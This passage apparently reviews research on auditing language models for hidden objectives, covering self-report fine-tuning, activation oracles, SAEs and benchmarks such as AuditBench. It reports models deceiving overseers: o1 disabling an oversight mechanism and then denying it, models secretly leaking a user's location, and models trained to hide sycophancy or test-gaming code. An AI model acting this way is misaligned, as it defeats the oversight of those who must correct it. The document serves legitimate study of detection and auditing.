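In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about it. According to Li, Phuong and Tan's summary in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to write insecure code could describe this behaviour, for example "The code I write is insecure". Betley and colleagues also used direct questions to look for backdoors, and suggested that self-descriptions could help flag unsafe behaviour.

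Such an answer is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model would not have given it anyway. Language models are trained on many texts about language models, so they can guess the faults of a typical chatbot. To control for this, we can ask the model from before fine-tuning the same question. Fine-tuning may also have made the model criticise itself on every subject, which is plausible here because training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. The invented numbers below illustrate how to separate these explanations. Each is the share of answers in which a model agrees with the statement.

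| Statement | Original model | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| My code is insecure | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| My translations are inaccurate | 5% | 45% | 5% |

Training on insecure code raised agreement with the first statement by 55 points. It also raised agreement with the second by 40 points, although the training had nothing to do with translation. Only the 15-point difference suggests knowledge of the code itself. The last column shows that training on just any code would not have had the same effect.

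Another control compares the target's predictions about itself with a different model's. Both models get the same sample of the target's answers and predict how the target will respond to new prompts. If the other model predicts equally well, the self-report adds nothing to what could be inferred from the outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) notes that evidence on whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves is mixed. One positive result is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where models explained their own computations better than a different model could, according to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025).

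A model can also have information about its behaviour and still deny it. Meinke and colleagues found that after OpenAI's o1 had taken a harmful action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, it kept denying this in most of its answers to follow-up questions. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

### Training a model to admit its errors

Li, Phuong and Tan tried to reduce such denials with self-report fine-tuning. They turned 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, into 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's replies, so it learned to give some false answers and then admit them.

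The test was very different from the training. GPT-4.1 worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns, such as planning a day trip. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) contained a hidden objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was. The control runs used the same tasks without a hidden objective.

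After fine-tuning, the model's answers identified hidden objectives with an average F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of control runs. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it consistently denied having a hidden objective. With equal numbers of control runs and runs with a hidden objective, always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none. Li, Phuong and Tan counted a detail only if it came up in at least half of ten repeated interviews. Adding an innocent cover story to the system prompt left the share of details unchanged on three of the four tasks.

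The fine-tuned model seems to have learned more than a habit of confessing. Li, Phuong and Tan also used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its apparent belief, mostly removed the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to call the wrong answer true restored much of the effect. It also mattered that the model generated the false answers itself, because it revealed no details of its objectives when trained only on the admissions.

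This is strong evidence that the model became more willing to disclose hidden objectives, but it hardly tests self-knowledge. The hidden objective was in the system prompt, so the model only had to report text it had just processed, and an auditor with access to the prompt could have read it directly. In a further experiment, the fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives almost as well when it answered questions about transcripts of tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out. Li, Phuong and Tan warn that the results may not extend to objectives acquired in training, which a model may pursue without being able to describe.

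Admitting the objective also meant disobeying the system prompt. In a separate test where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the fine-tuning reduced how often the model followed the system prompt from 72% to 61%. The researchers think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

A simpler method also works for some models. Li, Phuong and Tan forced Claude Sonnet 4 to begin its answers with an admission, and it went on to reveal every detail of the hidden objectives without any fine-tuning. When the prompt included a cover story, however, the share of details it revealed fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks, and the cover story appeared in nearly every interview. The two methods have not been compared directly on the same model, and Claude was more forthcoming to begin with, revealing up to 40% of the details in answer to plain questions.

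### Models trained to interpret activations

An auditor with access to activations doesn't have to rely on the target model's willingness to answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, train a copy of the target model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about the target's activations. They built its training data in three steps:

1. Put an instruction before an ordinary question, for example telling the target to imagine it is a pirate and then asking it the colour of the sky.
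2. Have another language model write questions and answers about the effect, such as how the assistant will speak (like a pirate).
3. Insert the target's activations into the decoder and train it to produce the answer.

If the decoder always received the activations from the instruction, it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. Pan and colleagues therefore often supply only the activations from the question about the sky. These still carry information about the pirate, because the target's attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations come from layer 15 of the target and enter the decoder at its first layer. The full dataset has 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts from a prompt.

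In one test, a hidden system prompt told the target to pretend to be a famous person, and the decoder received only activations from the user's messages. The decoder identified the person more often than GPT-4 did from the full visible conversation, by 2.7 percentage points for a varied list of people and 18.7 points for a list of scientists. It therefore recovered information that the visible text did not make clear, although that information was written in the target's prompt.

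Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach to a million training examples and call the result an activation oracle.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which words came just before or after these activations? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

The first task needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation vector, and the question. For a film review, the question might be whether the sentiment is positive, and the oracle answers yes or no. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the activation h at each placeholder to

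h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector from the target. This rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (6, 8), with length 10, and v is (0, 300), the result is (6, 18). Vectors of very different lengths, including differences between two models' activations and the directions of SAE latents, can therefore go into the same oracle.

Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took about ten hours on one H100 GPU. Karvonen and colleagues then used each oracle on fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining it. Later oracles take in more of the target's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) uses five neighbouring layers, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) transfers activations from every layer.

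### Where the answer comes from

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can answer correctly even if all it learns about the target is the input text. Suppose the target processes a sentence about the United States, and someone asks the oracle for the country's currency. The oracle could reconstruct the words "United States" from the target's activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion.

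Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this explanation on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of such methods. They compared the LatentQA decoder and Patchscope, which uses a copy of the model without further training, against the same language model given only the text.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
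| Patchscope with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Pan and colleagues reported that their decoder beat linear probes on the same kind of question by 32 points. That comparison left out the most relevant baseline, one that, unlike a probe, can use a language model's knowledge of currencies. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. They gave its imperfect reconstructions to Llama, whose average accuracy was again 0.64.

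These questions can't show whether a decoder gets its answers from the target, since both models have learned the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore taught the target facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. When a person's country fitted their name, the decoder named it correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. With fictional names and attributes, it never gave a correct answer. The researchers also taught the facts to the decoder but not to the target. A decoder that relied only on information from the target would have scored zero, but this one averaged 27% across the six attributes.

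The low scores may be partly because the activations for a name contain little of what the target has learned about the person. In a related test, linear probes recovered only about 25% of the facts. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their broader training data. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, the amount of oracle training made no clear difference. The oracles seem to extract some knowledge from the activations, since names give no clue to the right answer in this version.

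An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still run controls:

| Change to the procedure | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations with the target's input text | The text is enough to explain the answer |
| Use activations from an unrelated prompt | The answer probably comes from the question or the oracle's expectations |
| Use the original model's activations on the same prompt | Fine-tuning is probably not the source |
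| Reverse the order of two answer options | The order did not determine the answer |

The second row is the null control for this method. It needs no new training, but the main experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues do not include it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the control in the last row. It asks an oracle whether the target believes it is being evaluated or deployed, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results.

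Bauer and colleagues found a case in which activations helped. They asked why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 when given the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50 tokens' activations. Qwen3 8B scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. Text inversion can't easily explain this difference, because Qwen3 8B already had the text. A stronger language model might have done better with the same text, though.

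### SAEs, vague answers and wrong ones

Few studies compare these methods with SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on three kinds of model with planted secrets, and the oracles outperformed the best earlier methods that use activations. An SAE had been the best of those methods on only one task. These tests measure how well a method recovers a known secret, and the researchers wrote questions to suit them. They also trained oracles on about 45,000 labelled SAE latents. The labels cost roughly $1,000 to produce, and the results were too mixed to justify the added complexity.

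Asking a model directly can be enough when it isn't concealing the answer. In an informal test by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3 8B got three of 14 details wrong when describing the film *Her*. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of those were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the public Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. Bauer and colleagues partly blame the LatentQA training data, because the answers to its questions are often hard to recover from the activations, which rewards guessing. For their new training data, they split a model's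 written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. This and other changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where guessing scores 0. They describe the improvement as marginal in capability but substantial in usability.

They also found that some poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost any question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this bias gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. But the oracle assigned a higher probability to "Yes" when the target was sycophantic, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83.

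An oracle may also be unable to describe something that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words, so a failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence contains almost no information about whether its answer is correct.

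Repeating the question works better. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained, so the filter discarded roughly 60% of the correct answers. It also can't remove an error the oracle makes every time, such as assigning a person the country their name suggests.

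As in dataset diffing, a specific wrong answer does little harm, because an auditor can test it. If an oracle's answer is that a model learned from bad medical advice, the auditor can find out whether that's true by asking the model a few medical questions. No test would rule out an answer such as "the model is trying to be helpful", because it fits almost any chatbot.

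## Audits of models with planted secrets and behaviours

Usually nobody knows what an audit of a real model should find, so it's hard to tell which tool works best. Researchers therefore train test models to have a secret or behaviour and to deny it. They then give an investigator different tools and count how often the investigator names the right answer with each. The baseline is the same investigator without extra tools. Researchers have used this design to compare SAEs with activation oracles, the logit lens and plain questioning on the same task.

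The first audits used human investigators. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three did. But a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Later studies use language models as investigators because they can repeat an audit as often as needed with no memory of earlier attempts.

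White-box tools read or change the target model's activations, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. The simplest black-box tool is conversation, but a model trained to deny a secret may deny it when asked. This training mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant, so other black-box methods change its role. The investigator might write the beginning of the answer and let the model finish it, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain document.

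### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never writes it. The word doesn't appear in the training data either.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives a question together with a second instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows both but refuses to reveal the coded one.
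- Another version of Gemma 2 9B answers as if the user were a woman, or in a second variant a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

The auditor is a smaller language model that sees one exchange with the target and guesses the secret. In the white-box conditions, it also gets a list of tokens or labels, produced in one of three ways from one of the target's middle layers.

One is the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues used to interpret activation differences. Applied to a middle-layer activation h, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability:

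p = softmax(U × norm(h))

Here U is the matrix that scores possible next tokens, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the model represents "gold" in a middle layer and suppresses it later, the word can rank high in p even though it never appears in the answer.

A simpler variant skips U and the rescaling, and lists the tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with h.

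For the SAE, the researchers first had to choose among thousands of latents. They scored each latent f by

score(f) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ a_f(i) × log(1/d_f)

where S is a set of tokens in the exchange, a_f(i) is the latent's activation at token i, and d_f is how often the latent is active in a large collection of text. The second factor does the same job as the weight for rare words in BM25. Suppose a latent for polite refusals has an average activation of 3.0 and is active on 20% of tokens, and one for jewellery has an average of 1.2 but is active on only 0.1%. With natural logarithms, the refusal latent scores 3.0 × 1.6 = 4.8 and the jewellery latent 1.2 × 6.9 = 8.3, so jewellery ranks higher. The auditor then receives either the labels of the top latents or the tokens closest to their directions.

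The results below are for ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint or for advice about posture. For the word and the gender, the figures are the percentage of correct guesses. For the hidden instruction, the auditor makes five guesses, and the figure is the closest guess's similarity to the true instruction, from 0 to 100.

| What the auditor receives | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
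|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| SAE labels | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| Tokens closest to SAE latents | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

A null control supports the white-box results. Cywiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with activations from the original model, which had never learned the secret. With SAE labels from these activations, the auditor scored 50.0% on gender, which is chance, and 19.0% on the secret word, below the 42.1% it scored with the exchange alone. The irrelevant labels had misled it. The useful information must therefore come from the fine-tuning.

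An SAE may not be needed to extract the secrets. For the secret word, three methods that list tokens scored within about one point of each other, and two of them need no SAE. For the hidden instruction, comparing the activation directly with token embeddings beat both SAE variants. The SAE clearly led only on gender, and only through its labels. Labels are broader than tokens, which hurts when the secret is a specific word but may help when the evidence is many loosely related topics.

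The researchers ran the black-box methods only on direct questions about the secret, which the model usually refuses to answer.

| What the auditor receives | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE labels | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
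| Tokens closest to SAE latents | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Answer begun by the auditor | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User's message written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The black-box methods performed best in all three settings, by a wide margin on the hidden instruction. No method worked well on the secret word, though asking for the word in another language improved the black-box results. The white-box methods fell from about 85% to under 5% because a model can refuse to name its word without representing the word internally. An SAE can only show features that are active on the texts it is run on, so the choice of prompts limits white-box audits as well as comparisons of outputs.

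The figures also depend on how the researchers trained the secrets into the models. In an earlier draft, they used only a few hundred narrow examples for the Gemma models, and white-box methods did unrealistically well on the secret word. The methods were detecting the trace of narrow training that Minder and colleagues measured with average activation differences. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

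### What the auditor knew in advance

Cywiński and colleagues made the auditor's task much easier by telling it that the model had a secret word, followed a coded instruction, or knew the user's gender. In the gender setting, the auditor only had to choose between two answers. A score of 87% shows that the SAE labels contain evidence about gender and that a small language model can read it, but the auditor didn't have to work out that the secret was the user's gender.

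Kempf and colleagues gave no such hint when they compared the outputs of a Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman with those of the original model. Neither an SAE nor a language model found the assumption. The contrast shows that "man or woman?" is a much easier question than "what is odd about this model?", but it doesn't measure the value of the hint, because their experiment also used different prompts and used the SAE only to read texts.

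Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor a single exchange, and they point out that a person or a capable language model might uncover these secrets by talking to the models for longer.

### Fifty-six models and one agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a more open-ended task, with 14 behaviours planted in Llama 3.3 70B. Some appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others need a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, writing code that passes only the given test cases, or giving nothing but praise to Anthropic researchers.

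The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two methods of planting it with two methods of teaching denial. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when questioned. To create examples of denial, the researchers instructed a version of Claude to act as if it had the behaviour, provoked confessions from it, and had a language model rewrite them without the admission. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half with KTO, a stricter method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

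In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any denial training, and demonstration-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively. The team has since retrained the KTO models, so the current rates may differ slightly.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It is told that the target has one planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour is. By default, it can write system prompts for the target and converse with it. In each of 12 other configurations, it gets one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten descriptions of the behaviour, and a judge counts the run as a success if any of them is right. The agent audits each model 16 times per configuration, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

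| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

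In the second to fourth rows, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results. Petri is an open-source tool that turns short scenario descriptions into long test conversations. The agent gets summaries of 50 of these conversations and can look up the transcripts.

If runs are independent, the standard error of a difference between two tools is about 2.3 points. The three best tools therefore score far above the default agent, but without the helper they are indistinguishable from it. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a second kind of steering, which uses vectors that imitate a model about to confess, but both did worse than the best black-box tools.

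### Easy and hard targets

The averages hide large differences between the four types of model.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Denial training | Average of the five white-box tools | Black-box tools with generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 6.7 points above the default agent | Plain text reached 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below | Plain text reached 82.6% |
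| Demonstrations | Imitation only | About the same | Modest gains |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points below | At most 2.1 points above |

White-box tools clearly helped in only one of the four groups, and SAEs seem to have contributed little there. In that group, steering towards honesty scored 11 points below the default agent, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above the default agent. If SAEs and the logit lens added little, most of the gain came from activation oracles and the other kind of steering.

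The lead of the best black-box tool, having the model continue plain text, is nearly as uneven. This method succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the document-trained models and 58.0% overall, which implies an average of about 31% on the rest. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when asked to continue a document, which is close to reading the training data back out. The method works much less well on models trained on demonstrations.

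Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, and they suspect this makes all their models easier to audit than a model whose problem emerged in ordinary training. No tool did well on the hardest group, where the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

### How the SAE tool worked

The SAE comes from Goodfire and reads layer 50, like the one that Jiang and colleagues used to compare chatbots. The tool runs the target on 50 fixed questions about hidden goals and secrets, and takes the 50 strongest latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes latents for syntax, single words and generic chatbot behaviour, and scores how well the remaining latents at each token fit a common theme. The tool drops tokens with low scores.

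Several of these choices probably made the SAE miss some behaviours. The instructions for scoring a theme exclude latents about the assistant's style of communication, which could be the best evidence of flattery or of a model that grows more excitable as a conversation goes on. The agent can't choose the texts, so a latent that is active only in discussions of Russian foreign policy is unlikely to appear. The tool also ranks latents by strength, although the original Llama is public and the tool could have ranked them by how much each one changed. Wang and colleagues used that kind of ranking to find the toxic persona. *AuditBench* is therefore good evidence against this tool but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

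Its best-known SAE success concerns a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with the SAE did so in 8 of 16. The SAE tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about policy until it noticed that the scepticism applied only to AI.

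A gap of 1 against 8 would arise by chance in about 1.6% of comparisons, which isn't convincing on its own when there are 56 models to pick an example from. The success is still credible because of how the agent got from the latents to the answer. However, the target was one of the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the cut-off for the SAE's theme scores. Other tools also did better on this model. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools with generated prompts did so in 15.

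With the model that praises researchers from Anthropic, having the model write the user's messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on demonstrations. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. None of the white-box tools helped with this model.

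### Why good evidence can fail to help

Before running the full agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, without talking to the target. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would help an auditor find it. Some tools did well on these tests without improving the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

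Agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The version with generated prompts reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Both versions rely on the same property of the model, but the plain version leaves the agent to try many inputs itself.

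A tool can also distract the agent from methods that would have worked. With Petri's transcripts, the agent recognised a model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised a model that puts animal welfare above the user's request in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

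The third reason, which matters most for SAEs, is that recognising that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than inferring the answer from the evidence. For the model that writes code to pass only the given tests, the SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. A judge who knows the behaviour can see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the pattern. Agents also misread black-box evidence, mistaking a model's rising enthusiasm for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it plainly.

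Readers of many published SAE discoveries are closer to the judge's position than the agent's. They see a latent's label next to the finding it led to, so getting from one to the other looks easy. Measuring how hard it is requires starting from the full list of latents without knowing which one matters. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do this better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. It could also narrow for black-box tools, since a stronger agent would write better prompts by itself.

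### Latents or training data

None of the tools in *AuditBench* searches the target model's training data, so its ranking of them can't show whether an auditor with access to both the latents and the data should inspect the latents or search the data.

In the 2025 human auditing game, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had access to the model and its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. All three found the objective through a small set of training documents that described it. Some located these documents through SAE latents that were highly active on them, so they were using the SAE partly to search the training data. Keyword search and embedding search are alternatives for that task, and either would have taken less work to set up.

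*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's later auditing agents, including an investigator that combines conversation with data analysis. In testing, the agents uncovered hidden goals. When an agent has several tools, its success doesn't show which one was responsible unless someone also runs it with each tool removed.

Adding a search tool to *AuditBench* would be easy because its training data is public, but searching the current data would be trivial. Each of the 40,000 documents probably describes the behaviour on its first page, and half of the conversations in the other kind of dataset demonstrate it. A fair test would require hiding a few hundred such texts among millions of ordinary ones, training the model on the mixture, and giving one agent the latents and another a search engine.

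### Secrets that no researcher planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies censored models from Chinese developers instead of models with planted secrets. These models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. They also sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of the true information.

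The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, 10 for tuning and 90 for testing. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts for the answers, and a model from another company checked them. The researchers then measured how many of these facts each method elicited from two Qwen3 models.

The most reliable methods for getting the censored facts were having the model continue plain text, putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller model stated correctly over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the facts. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat also helped, so some methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship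 rather than by encouraging honesty.

Having the model write the user's message was the best method for all three of the secrets planted by Cywiński and colleagues, but it made the Qwen3 models less honest than asking them normally did. How tools rank on planted secrets can evidently change when the secret comes from a developer's own training.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried an SAE, encouraged by earlier SAE results on planted objectives. A few latents seemed to provide information that wasn't in the text, but most just matched the tokens that activated them. The researchers found no evidence that the SAE was effective at bringing out the hidden facts, though they don't rule out that one could work on future models. They had kept words related to China out of the labels so that the SAE couldn't be used to search its own example texts. This makes the test stricter than an auditor would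 need, since an auditor could use a hint from any source.

The study is more informative about elicitation than about discovery, because the researchers knew which subjects the models censor and asked about them directly. An auditor who didn't know about the censorship would first have to come up with the questions.

### From planted problems to unplanted ones

A high success rate on planted behaviours is not enough to justify confidence in an audit of a real model. In *AuditBench*, every model has a planted behaviour, the agent can rely on that, and nine wrong guesses out of ten carry no penalty. Someone auditing a real model also needs to know how often the same procedure reports a convincing problem in a harmless model.

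Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of real models have a serious hidden problem. An audit names the problem in half of these cases, and it reports something equally alarming in 10% of harmless models. The chance that an alarming report is correct is then

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%

and a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden problem only from 5% to about 3%. Halving the false alarms would raise the 21% to about 34%. Steering towards honesty shows that the danger is real, because it led agents to investigate faults that the models did not have.

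In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two is a small sample, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic also had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour.

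One comparison does not rely on a planted secret. It builds on CHIVE, a pipeline described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which looks for small changes to a prompt that alter a model's behaviour. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each prompt, and an investigator model reads them. In a follow-up test, other agents received a transcript and judged whether a certain edit would change the behaviour, as claimed. Some could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a similar tool that puts activations into words. None of the agents with these tools did better than an agent that saw only the transcript. The test measured how well agents check explanations, and an SAE might be more useful for finding them.

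*AuditBench* also reports an unplanned discovery. As a quality check, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for behaviours that nobody had planted. The scan found one that they could reproduce, in which some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote a reply from the user. The fault appeared in about 20% of the transcripts, nearly always in KTO models. The researchers traced it to the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. On 20 test prompts, ten from conversations in which the fault had occurred and ten on unrelated topics, the worst model's rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

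They then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using both their outputs and average activation differences. The false user messages were gone, but the comparisons revealed other side effects of the fine-tuning. The models sometimes wandered off topic, and they made up details they could not have known, such as their own parameter counts.
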